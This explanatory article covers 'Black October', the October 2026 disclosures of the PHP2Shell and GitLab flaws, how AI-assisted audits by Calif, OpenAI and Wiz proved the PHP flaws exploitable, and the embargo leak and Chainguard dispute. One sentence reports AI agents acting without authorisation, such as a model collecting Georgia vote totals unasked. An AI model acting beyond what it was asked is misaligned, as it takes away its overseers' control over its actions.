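# The October 2026 wave of critical software vulnerability disclosures ("Black October")

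## What happened in October 2026, and what the name covers

"Black October" is a nickname for a cluster of critical software vulnerabilities that became public in October 2026. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its owner did not allow. The best known were two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind a large majority of websites. Two others were in GitLab, a platform where companies store, test and build their code. Researchers had found the PHP flaws with the help of AI models, and the month's events revived an older argument about how dangerous such models are once anyone can download them. Many people also use the nickname more broadly for the month's hacks and thefts, whether or not these were connected to the PHP and GitLab flaws.

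### The sequence of events

GitLab was first, releasing updates on 12 October for customers who run its software on their own servers. *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine* (Smith, 2026) reported that the updates fixed 24 vulnerabilities, one of which had a severity score of 10.0, the highest on the standard scale. *GitLab Warns of CVSS 10.0 Flaw That Could Allow Server Takeover* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) identified that vulnerability as CVE-2026-97229. GitLab.com, which the company hosts itself, was already running the fixed code, so only customers with their own installations needed to update urgently.

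PHP followed a week later. Its maintainers had planned to release fixes for two critical flaws on Thursday 22 October. The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language. The maintainers moved the release forward by a day, according to the software developer Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026), and published four repaired versions of PHP on Wednesday 21 October. For most of a day, the existence of two serious flaws was publicly known and there was no official fix. The name PHP2Shell was already in use before the release, appearing in the headline of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), which described the flaws as unpatched.

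On the same Wednesday GitLab published fixes for a second flaw with a score of 10.0, CVE-2026-110264. Rojas (2026) noted in *GitLab patches maximum-severity flaw dating back to 2014* that it affected versions going back to GitLab 7.0, from 2014. The updates of 12 October did not protect against it, and eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) stressed that customers who had updated promptly nine days earlier had to do so again. GitLab issued three new versions the first time and seven the second, covering more of the older releases.

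Silcock's list of that week's disclosures also has entries for eMudhra, which issues the digital certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity; the hosting company Railway; the musl library that many Linux programs depend on; the AI tool LiteLLM; the database company PingCAP; and a set of Linux vulnerabilities that somebody posted in the wrong group chat. A third critical PHP flaw became public on 23 October, two days after the emergency release.

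On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the PHP2Shell flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that CISA had said on 21 October that it had not seen attackers using the flaws.

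Repairs continued well into November. The third PHP flaw still had no official fix on 19 November, when *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) described the coming updates. Later that day, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### The terms, with PHP as the example

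An *exploit* is a working way of using a vulnerability. It may come years after the first signs of a flaw, as happened with the first of the two PHP flaws. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed signs of the underlying problem while fixing an issue that an outside audit had found. The PHP Foundation writes that an exploit seemed possible in theory at the time, but nobody found a concrete route to one, and problems with clearer consequences took priority. In August 2026 outside researchers reported that they could use the problem to take over a server, and it became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security.

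Those researchers had achieved *remote code execution* (often "RCE"), which means running one's own program on someone else's computer over a network. It is about the worst outcome a flaw in server software can have, since the attacker can then generally do whatever the server software can do, such as reading a site's data or changing its pages. Both PHP flaws allow it "under the right conditions", in the foundation's words, and the attacker needs no account or password. Nearly every news story reported that PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, but that is the share of sites that use the language. The share that an attacker could have taken over was presumably lower, because it depends on how each server runs PHP. Researchers demonstrated a takeover with default settings for one common arrangement, while for another their attack also depended on the particular website's code.

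A *CVE identifier* (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue number of a vulnerability, which lets software maintainers and system administrators be sure they mean the same flaw. PHP2Shell is the joint name of CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. A rise in the number of CVEs shows that people are finding and reporting more flaws, but as The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) pointed out, it does not show that successful attacks are rising at the same rate. The number of CVEs is also much smaller than the number of reports. Between 1 July and 21 October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

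The *CVSS score* (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is a standard rating of severity from 0 to 10, and "critical" means 9.0 or above. The PHP team's advance notice, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *The Hackening*, gave both PHP flaws 9.2. The leaked information had put them at 10.0, according to Silcock. Both GitLab flaws scored higher than either PHP flaw, yet PHP caused far more alarm. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage follows on an affected system, but not how many systems there are, and PHP is on vastly more servers than GitLab.

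Publishing the details of a serious software flaw informs attackers at the same time as the people who must fix it. Finders therefore usually follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the maintainers first and the public learns of the flaw only when a fix is ready. The agreed period of secrecy is called an *embargo*. The PHP embargo lasted from the reports in August until the leak in October. By the end it included people outside the PHP team, because companies that distribute their own builds of PHP also have to prepare fixed copies. Mowshowitz quotes the head of one such company, Dan Lorenc, who first heard of the problem on the Friday before the release and then helped test the fixes.

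An embargo has to cover the fix as well as the flaw, because anybody can compare the repaired code with the old code and see what changed. Silcock argues that AI models have made this comparison very fast. When maintainers announce a security fix, people use models to search recent changes for the likely repair and work backwards from it to an exploit. Silcock would therefore assume that no exploit is in circulation only until a fix is announced. If that is right, it helps explain why two bare catalogue numbers that appeared on 20 October were enough to disrupt a plan that had held for more than two months.

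The last term is *open-weight model*. A model's parameters, or weights, are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, where it can refuse requests, keep records and block users who misbehave. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Silcock names two models in connection with the discovery of the PHP flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and both are closed. PHP2Shell is therefore evidence of what advanced models can do in security research, but only indirect evidence about open-weight models.

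### Where the name came from, and what people put under it

The nickname dates from the week of the PHP release. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, said on 30 October that the term had appeared the week before, and linked it to a post on the social network X from an account called DevMuzzammil. The link is good evidence of an early use, but someone may have used the phrase sooner. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) uses the name for the rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, with PHP2Shell and GitLab as the leading examples, and to mark the point at which the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. He also links to a Wall Street Journal report, with the nickname in its headline, on the strain on incident responders, the specialists companies call in after a break-in. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin,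 2026), an Axios report from the same day, attached the name to the outlet's earlier story about PHP.

Others had already applied the name more broadly. On 27 October The Daily Dot described a Reddit discussion, with more than 1,300 upvotes, in which people grouped the PHP and GitLab flaws with vulnerabilities in Node.js (a system for running JavaScript on servers) and break-ins at hosting, software-distribution and certificate companies. Two days later, in Fortune, Lake used the name for all of the month's incidents, including cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had done things nobody had authorised. For example, an Anthropic model had collected vote totals from a Georgia state website without being asked.

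By late November, coverage was using the name mainly for cyberattacks and treating the disclosures as secondary. Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, applied it to attacks on hundreds of organisations, including Sony, the State Bank of India and the US Federal Election Commission. Ma presented the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as the climax and gave PHP one sentence. A Reuters story of 1 December, which appeared in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), traced the name to "a series of high-profile breaches attributed to AI tools".

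So the name has no fixed boundary, and accounts of it include events from before October. The Daily Dot mentions an April-to-July compromise of the update servers for AOMEI Backupper, a backup program. One of Lake's examples of a misbehaving agent comes from a test in July.

The Reuters story rests on a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October, while two, Sophos and Huntress, saw no change from the year before. The survey is useful evidence about break-ins, but it does not show how many of them involved the PHP or GitLab flaws. Readers who take "Black October" to mean both the disclosures and the break-ins could easily assume that it does. The narrower sense, which covers only the disclosures, is easier to check because most of the main ones have a catalogue number, a date and a published fix.

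Some writers use the name with reservations. Irei (2026) calls the month "so-called 'Black October'" in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, a TechTarget piece from 3 December, and asks whether the security profession overreacted.

A rival label, "The Hackening", is the title of Mowshowitz's post of 23 October. It came from talk at a small conference the week before, where people used it for something still to come. Many there expected advanced AI to make the internet a severely hostile place within 6 to 12 months, and some worried that one would have to assume an attacker controlled any connected phone. Mowshowitz presents the PHP affair as the start of this, so "The Hackening", unlike "Black October", implies a forecast.

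### April 2026: Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The forecast followed the AI company Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project was built around a new model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into exploits. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Its reasoning, which Lambert quotes, was that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

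Commentators put it more strongly. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote that the model would give attackers a "cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (exploits for flaws that the maintainers do not yet know about) for nearly all the world's software, and predicted chaos. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be a disaster if criminals or hostile states got the model. Lambert collected these remarks in October as a sceptic looking for overstatement, so they are probably among the more alarmed reactions in April. They still show what harm people feared if the model were released, and why Lambert's later suggestion that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine drew so much criticism.

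Earlier in 2026 the PHP Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on open-source software, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. But the foundation says that reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, received from August onward, made the full impact of the 2024 problem clear.

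## How the PHP flaws were found

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the PHP2Shell flaws in 2024, but nobody showed that an attacker could use it until August 2026. Accounts of the discovery differ mostly in emphasis. The AI company OpenAI and the security company Wiz stress what AI models made possible in 2026, while some news reports stress that PHP's maintainers had known of a problem for two years without fixing it.

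### The two flaws

PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. With the first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, a request that reached this limit at exactly the wrong moment could leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP would later treat as valid. With the second, CVE-2026-109619, a fatal error that stopped a request at the wrong point could leave something behind that allowed a later request to use memory that had belonged to the earlier one. The PHP Foundation described the flaws in these general terms on the day of the release.

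Mistakes of this kind often only crash a program. They become critical if an attacker can use the corrupted memory to run code, and proving that can take far more work than noticing the mistake. The foundation reports stronger proof for the first flaw, since researchers took over a server with default settings. For the second, it confirmed memory misuse and a crash, and the person who reported the flaw also took over one real-world application.

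Both flaws are in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors. Nearly every request uses those parts, so a site could be exposed even if its owner wrote careful code. The flaws were also hard to fix, because changing code that every site depends on can break existing websites or slow them all down. It can also force developers outside the PHP project to change the extensions (add-on modules) they maintain.

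The count of two flaws partly reflects how they were catalogued. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari, Ohfeld and colleagues, 2026), Wiz's account of its findings, describes four exploitable bugs that share the two catalogue numbers and reports that other variants of the same problem exist in the code. Tzadik and colleagues also wrote on 21 October that the official fix addressed the underlying problem and removed every variant. This was too optimistic, because one of the seven critical flaws PHP repaired in November resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

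### How old the flaws are

Reports have put the age of the flaws at both 14 and 22 years, but 14 is better supported. Tzadik and colleagues found that at least one of the flaws affects nearly every version of PHP since 5.4, released in 2012. TWiT's *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026), a summary of an episode of the podcast Security Now, also counts from 2012.

The figure of 22 years presumably counts from the release of PHP 5.0 in 2004. Some early coverage listed only the major versions affected. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026), for example, reported that the flaws were "said to affect PHP versions 5, 6, 7, and 8". That list was evidently not checked carefully, because it includes version 6, which the PHP project abandoned before release.

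The date may instead come from Calif, the security company that first reported the problem in August, which begins its history of the flaws in 2004. According to Calif's *php2shell* (2026), the researcher Stefan Esser found the first flaw that let an attacker use PHP's memory limit to take over a server that year. Esser's flaw is a precedent for PHP2Shell, so counting from 2004 gives the age of this type of problem rather than the age of PHP2Shell itself.

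Wiz's researchers write in one place that the underlying flaws had existed "for decades" and in another that they had stayed hidden for more than a decade. They trace the bugs to PHP design decisions, some more than ten years old. Versions from as far back as 14 years ago probably contain at least one of the flaws, and some of the design behind them may be older.

### The 2024 audit and the stalled repair

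At least one clue appeared before 2024. Calif points to a 2020 bug report in which someone told the PHP project that running out of memory could stop PHP from cleaning up temporary files. The problem seemed harmless, and little came of the report.

In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. The security company Quarkslab carried it out, and the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, paid for it. The PHP Foundation writes that one of its contracted developers then found the first signs of the memory problem while fixing an issue that Quarkslab had reported. Calif writes that the auditors themselves found the problem. The foundation is probably right, since it was paying the developer and its account is more specific. In both accounts people found the weakness, and neither mentions help from AI.

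The security team tried to repair it. Its members developed several competing approaches, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing PHP code, giving attackers new ways to knock a site offline, or requiring changes to so many outside extensions that coordinating them seemed impossible. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on which drawbacks to accept. Its members feared the consequences of shipping the wrong fix, and the few developers who knew this part of PHP well enough had many other duties. Nobody had a working exploit that would have forced a decision, so work on the fix stopped and restarted for months.

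The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the way the security team made decisions and its lack of resources. An organisation has little reason to exaggerate its own failure, so the first half of that explanation is easy to believe. The second half also served the foundation's interests, because, as Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reported, it was asking the companies that run on PHP to pay for more security work. It may well be true all the same. (The team has since begun to change how it makes decisions, as part of a wider set of reforms.)

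The PHP team drafted several repairs but failed to choose one, so the flaw stayed in every copy of PHP for about two more years. For users, the result was the same as if the team had done nothing, but some reports made the episode sound worse than it was. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that officials "took no action" in 2024, and Silcock wrote that they "basically ignored" the problem.

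### The Claude Mythos scan

The PHP Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, which could have shown how serious the memory problem was. The foundation does not report what the scan found, but the scan presumably did not produce a working exploit for the problem, since the foundation made it the top priority only after the August reports.

That is somewhat surprising, given how good the model was at this kind of work. But one scan is weak evidence of what a model can do. The foundation does not say how long the scan ran, how much of PHP it covered, or whether anyone pointed the model to the developer's concern from 2024. Searching generally for flaws is a different task from trying to turn one suspected flaw into an exploit.

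Other AI-assisted searches had missed the problem too. Calif's researchers did not expect to find anything critical when they began their audit because, they said with some exaggeration, "everyone and every lab" had already examined PHP extensively with AI. Calif had also published its own research on PHP earlier in the year, in which it looked for leftovers of an older type of flaw and found nothing that an attacker could use against a default installation.

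### Calif's audit under Patch the Planet

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 to help open-source maintainers find and repair flaws in their software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an initiative, built with the security company Trail of Bits, that combines AI-assisted research with expert human review. Calif and HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, were also partners from the start, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). OpenAI reasoned that AI models were finding flaws faster than people could repair them, and that many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

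Calif chose PHP because so many websites depend on it. Esser put the company in touch with Volker Dusch, the PHP Foundation's AI security engineer, who agreed to take part. The audit began on 30 July. OpenAI confirmed in a post on 21 October 2026 that the audit used GPT-5.6 Sol.

The human researchers mainly contributed a good idea of where to look. The researcher who wrote Calif's account had followed Esser's work on PHP since childhood and remembered the memory-limit flaw of 2004. The company's researchers got their first result on 1 August, two days into the audit, by "asking the right questions" about Esser's earlier findings. It was enough to build an attack on WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites. They kept looking because they believed the first bug is not usually the best one, and found two more that gave reliable exploits for two common ways of running PHP.

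A Calif researcher whom the foundation names as Ryan A reported the problem to PHP on 11 August. It had the same root cause as the 2024 problem. Who in this group should get the credit is less clear, because Greig reports that Calif credited another researcher on social media with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit.

Calif said it had used only generally available models, with no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model (Constantin, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*). If Calif did not need a restricted model such as Claude Mythos, somebody else with the same knowledge of PHP could have done similar work with a model that was already available, unless its provider refused the requests or noticed what the person was doing.

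### OpenAI and Wiz

OpenAI also reported the same root cause to PHP on 11 August. The PHP Foundation describes this report as independent of Calif's, but does not say which model OpenAI's researchers used or how they divided the work with it. OpenAI was also funding Calif's audit. Even if neither team knew what the other had found, both were examining the same software at the same time under related programmes, so the matching dates are less significant than they would be for two unconnected groups.

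Wiz, which belongs to Google Cloud, is a better example of independent discovery. It sent its report on 24 August, 13 days after the other two, and OpenAI credits it with finding both flaws on its own. Wiz used a system called Wiz Atlas with two general models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif also used one of these models, so there was still some overlap.

Tzadik and colleagues give the models more credit than Calif does. They write that proving the flaws exploitable took a very complex chain of steps, "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that the attack had to be adapted to each target, which required a lot of testing and debugging. With the models' help, they developed working exploits for several applications in hours.

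On 18 September OpenAI reported further ways to attack PHP through the same problem. The foundation's security staff had by then treated the repair as their top priority for more than five weeks, and the release was still a month away. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to the complexity of the repair, which required major changes to PHP's engine.

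The better-supported list of discoverers for August and September is Calif, OpenAI and Wiz. Some coverage, including Greig's, also lists Trail of Bits among the companies that found the same vulnerabilities, but the foundation says only that Trail of Bits had more recently been auditing PHP.

### Chainguard's rediscovery

Chainguard, a security company that supplies ready-made builds of open-source software, found the problem in a single night. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises a post about it by the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company searched using its own tools and a frontier AI model, which Lorenc does not name, with a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. On Saturday, Chainguard received the full details and confirmed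 that some of its findings matched the original report.

Chainguard did its own search, but it knew that PHP had a serious flaw somewhere. A team that knows this can keep going after unpromising early results, spend more on the search, and quickly discard minor findings. The earlier AI-assisted audits that Calif mentions presumably began without that knowledge.

Lorenc also had a reason to stress how easy the search had been. He released repaired builds before the embargo ended, a decision that the PHP Foundation condemned, and one of the reasons he gave was how little effort it took to find the bug and build an exploit. But if his account is roughly right, a competent team could find a critical flaw within hours of hearing a rumour that it existed, which would make any embargo involving many people less effective.

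### Did AI make the difference?

The timing is the best evidence that it did. At least some PHP developers had known about the weakness since 2024, but no one had found a concrete way to exploit it. Calif then had its first result two days into an AI-assisted audit, Wiz reported working attacks before the end of the same month, and Chainguard needed one night. The Tom's Hardware headline described a two-year-old bug that had "stumped human developers" and that AI-assisted researchers had turned into working exploits in two weeks.

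The developers had set the theoretical exploit aside for more pressing problems, so "stumped" overstates how hard they had tried. Nothing in the PHP Foundation's account suggests that anyone worked full time on attacking the weakness. In 2026, several teams of specialists searched hard for such attacks, with funding and substantial computing power. That increase in effort must explain some of the difference between the two years, but nobody has tested what equally skilled researchers could find in the same two weeks without a model.

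The events of 2004 also show that people can do this kind of work without AI. Calif recalls that Esser considered his memory-limit flaw too dangerous to publish the exploit, and that two companies selling exploits later developed their own private exploits for it. The 2026 flaws may have been much harder to exploit, as Wiz's researchers say, but they were judging their own work, and Wiz's owner sells one of the models. Calif also had a reason to stress human expertise, because it sells expertise.

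The two companies' accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Calif mostly describes how it decided where to look, and its researchers' knowledge of Esser's work was decisive in that choice. Wiz mostly describes turning a flaw into an exploit, which involves a lot of trial and error. It seems plausible that models helped much more with writing exploits than with deciding where to look. Silcock, a software developer rather than a security specialist, similarly writes that models are very good at turning even a vague description of a theoretical vulnerability into a full exploit.

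Chainguard's experience is the main reason to doubt this division of labour. Calif wrote in October that no model could find "all bugs" with simple prompts, "at least for now", and Chainguard then reported finding this one with a basic prompt. The two statements are compatible, because finding one severe bug is much easier than finding them all. But Chainguard apparently found the bug without Calif's knowledge of PHP's history. It is unclear from Lorenc's account whether the hint that a flaw existed made up for that lack of knowledge or the unnamed model was good enough not to need it.

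A person had noticed the first PHP flaw two years earlier, so it is misleading to say that AI discovered it. The foundation reports no such earlier sighting of the second. It is more accurate to say that AI made it much easier to prove that the first flaw was dangerous. This mattered because the repair had stalled partly because no attack was known. The argument over whether the problem deserved priority ended within a day of Calif's report.

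The models did not shorten the repair nearly as much. The release came about ten weeks after Calif's report, although the foundation had several people working on the problem full time and, towards the end, around the clock. They still had to make a change deep inside PHP without breaking the software that depends on it, which the security team had been unable to do in 2024. When OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, it said that repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and PHP2Shell fits that description.

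### False reports and unrealistic exploits

The PHP security team also receives a great many AI-assisted reports that yield nothing useful. The PHP Foundation writes that AI-assisted research has greatly increased the number of reports.

Since July, the team has published 15 CVEs and received more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or unreproducible. The share of worthless reports may be lower than these counts suggest, because one CVE can cover several valid reports, as happened with PHP2Shell, and a duplicate may describe a real flaw that someone else reported first. Duplicates should become more common as more people use similar models to search the same code. The foundation does not say how many of the 100 or so bad reports involved AI. Even so, the team had to check several reports for each flaw it published, and some of the people checking them also had to write the fixes.

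The team uses AI models to help validate reports and group those with the same root cause. The foundation has also added an OpenAI tool, Daybreak Red, to test whether a claimed exploit works. A person still makes every decision and works on every patch. Other organisations had a similar load. In the post that Barnes summarised, Lorenc said Chainguard had been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months, but he did not say how many were valid.

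The number of reports helps explain the decisions of 2024. A small team that cannot investigate everything will reasonably put problems with a demonstrated effect ahead of theoretical ones, and a working exploit is the clearest demonstration. But this rule relies on exploits being hard to produce. If a model can turn a theoretical problem into an exploit in a few days, the lack of a known exploit is a much weaker reason to wait than it used to be.

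Some critics doubt that AI-made exploits work under realistic conditions. Silcock summarises Elias Taylor's argument that people had exaggerated the danger of PHP2Shell. Taylor reasons that language models tend to overreport vulnerabilities and often produce supposed exploits that cheat or rest on bad assumptions. In one example, the exploit works only if the attacker has already found another way to make the server run uploaded code. Silcock also cites LiveOverflow, who makes videos about computer security, on how easy models have made it to produce worthless exploits.

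This is a convincing description of many AI-assisted reports, and it fits what the PHP team found in its own inbox. But it doesn't apply to PHP2Shell, because the takeover of a server with default settings did not rely on any such assumption. Three companies reported the same underlying problem, and the foundation is unlikely to have made the repair its top priority for ten weeks if the exploit only worked in artificial conditions.

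In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, the security researcher Pavur (2026) raised a more limited doubt, about whether unskilled people with an AI model could now break into any website they liked. News reports had given the impression that anyone could take over any of the millions of servers running PHP by sending a few requests. The discoveries of August do not show that unskilled people could do this. Calif and Wiz are teams of professionals, their attacks depended on how each server ran PHP, and Wiz's researchers had to adapt theirs to individual targets even with the best models available to them.

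## How the planned PHP disclosure broke down

The PHP project releases source code, but most websites run a ready-made copy built by someone else. Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat each package PHP for their own versions of Linux. Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, carries official PHP images (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run), which others use to build further images. Each supplier needs time to build and test a fixed copy. If the maintainers had published the fix without warning, attackers could have studied it before most users had anything to install. The maintainers therefore had to tell many organisations in advance, which made the flaw harder to keep secret.

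### Who knew in advance

Barnes (2026) describes the preparations in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, based on an interview with the PHP Foundation's AI security engineer. Distributors received the patch early so that their users could update as soon as the flaws became public. The PHP team also helped coordinate backports (fixes adapted to older software) for PHP versions it no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz approached the large cloud hosts that the team had no direct contact with. Cloudflare and other sellers of web application firewalls, which block malicious traffic before it reaches a site, prepared rules to protect sites that did not update right away.

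By the end, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member whom Barnes quotes. OpenAI says it led a coalition for two months, with PHP's maintainers in charge of the fixes and the release. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies kept quiet because current models can produce exploits for a new flaw so quickly.

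This is much simpler for a small project. On 19 August, eight days after the first reports from Calif and OpenAI, the PHP Foundation published *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) for people who maintain software written in PHP. It tells them to keep a flaw out of public issues, pull requests and commit messages, then to release the fixed version, publish the advisory and announce it, in that order. One maintainer could do all of this in an afternoon without telling anybody else beforehand, but the maintainers of PHP itself could not.

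The release was originally planned for Thursday 22 October, but the foundation says it brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, after the leak. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) gives the original date as 21 October and treats the later date as a leaker's mistake. The article appeared on the morning of 21 October and probably relied on the revised schedule.

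### The leak

The main events took less than 24 hours.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin circulating online | The PHP Foundation |
| 20 October, after the leak | PHP announces a release for 14:00 the next day | Poireault |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake | Constantin |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired builds | Barnes |
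| 21 October, 14:00 | Announced time of the coordinated release | Mowshowitz |

Some people may have heard rumours a day earlier. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says news started to leak on Monday 19 October and Tuesday 20 October. Greig, writing on 21 October, also dates the first rumours to two days before, which was Monday. The foundation says only that the process worked well until two days ahead of the target date, which points to Tuesday. Greig may have misread the foundation's wording, but Lorenc was describing what he saw himself.

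The best-known leak was a post on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion forum unrelated to the news site The Hacker News. The post gave the two identifiers and said that both flaws had the maximum severity score, affected versions as old as PHP 5, allowed server takeover and would become public on 22 October. The score was wrong. Constantin reports that the leaked release time was also wrong, presumably because of the hour, since the date matched the original plan. No technical details had leaked at that point. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the two identifiers were awaiting disclosure.

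The user who wrote the post later apologised. The Tom's Hardware article *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had wanted to alert others who plan around PHP's four-week release cycle and did not know about any embargo; a contact had said there was none. Someone who knew about the flaws had apparently passed on the news without mentioning the embargo. Other users were also leaking the news, so it would probably have come out that day anyway.

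The foundation then had to choose a new date. Distributors were still packaging the fix, and an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to update. Waiting until Thursday would have given attackers almost two days' notice that two serious flaws existed. The foundation settled on 14:00 on Wednesday, about 23 hours after the identifiers began to spread.

The PHP project announced this in a public notice, which the PHP website lists under 20 October, although Poireault dates it to the 21st. The project reserved the right to release earlier if details of either flaw became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. In its version on X, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the foundation also warned that one volunteer-run source of PHP packages would not have updates in time, and urged that source's users to switch to another supplier. The volunteer prepared the updates in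 time after all. Moving the release by a day evidently strained the people who had to package it.

Before the repaired releases came out, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont worked out the likely version numbers of all four from PHP's pre-release builds, and he was right about each one. The numbers were of no use to an attacker, but people were clearly going through everything PHP had made public.

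Then Calif, which had kept the secret since August, accidentally published a video at about 20:00. It showed the company's exploit working against several targets and revealed additional details. Calif deleted the video, but copies were already spreading. The foundation says the video "accelerated development" of other people's exploits. The video was probably more useful to attackers than anything else that became public on 20 October.

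It apparently did not help them much that night. The security team examined several supposed exploits that circulated on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Dusch told Barnes that several of those he checked succeeded only against a specially modified PHP image, not the standard one from Docker Hub.

PHP had said that it might release early if details became public, and the video had now made some public. The foundation kept to 14:00 anyway. Adermann says that the people in charge reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information came in, and the distributors' unfinished work was a good reason to wait. But not everyone in the group agreed that waiting was still safer.

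### The dispute over Chainguard

Chainguard had received the patch in advance on the same basis as other distributors. It published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before the coordinated release. It was then shortly after midnight on the US west coast, which is why Lorenc describes publishing as a decision he made on Tuesday night.

Greig quotes the foundation's objection that Chainguard had given attackers a repaired binary to examine before most PHP users had a fix to install. A binary is the compiled program that a computer runs. It is harder to read than the source code people write, but someone can still compare the old and new binaries to find out what changed. Dusch told Barnes that turning a fix into an exploit now takes far less time than it used to, even with only the binary. The foundation also accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of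 work by many parties.

Lorenc apologised for the stress he had caused the maintainers and praised their work, but he defended the decision. His reasons were that Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, that much about the coming fixes was already public, and that attackers were already exploiting the flaw. By Tuesday night, he said, several other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits "in the wild". He added that the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow early release when a flaw is already being exploited, and that Chainguard had made its builds available to everyone, not just its customers.

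Adermann, who says he wrote the foundation's statement, called the claim about confirmed exploits false. He says that people on the Slack channel Lorenc was referring to had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had reported a successful exploit by the time of the release.

The channel is private, so outsiders cannot check what the vendors wrote. But the two accounts may be compatible, because "exploits in the wild" can mean attempts as well as successes. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. Lorenc could have been right that attackers were trying to use the flaws, and Adermann could have been right that nobody had shown them succeeding.

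Barnes, who runs a PHP news site and sides with the foundation, replies that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended whenever people reported probing would never last. This is convincing for the routine scanning that every server on the internet receives, but less so for attempts aimed at these two unpublished flaws, which would suggest that an attacker already knew about them. Neither Lorenc nor Adermann makes clear which kind of probing the vendors had seen.

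Lorenc's point that Chainguard found the flaw easily can support either side. If attackers can find it in a night, keeping the fix secret protects users less than it used to. But the same tools make it easier to find the flaw by working backwards from a repaired build, and an attacker who has that build can skip the search and be certain the flaw is real.

The uneven split of benefits and risks is a bigger problem for him. Anyone could download the builds, but a site that got PHP from Debian or a hosting company could not easily switch suppliers within six hours, which fell at night for much of the world. Chainguard's existing users gained the most, while the added risk fell on everyone else, including customers of distributors that had kept to the agreement. Dusch called it "a rough sell" to claim to be working on security while leaving most people exposed.

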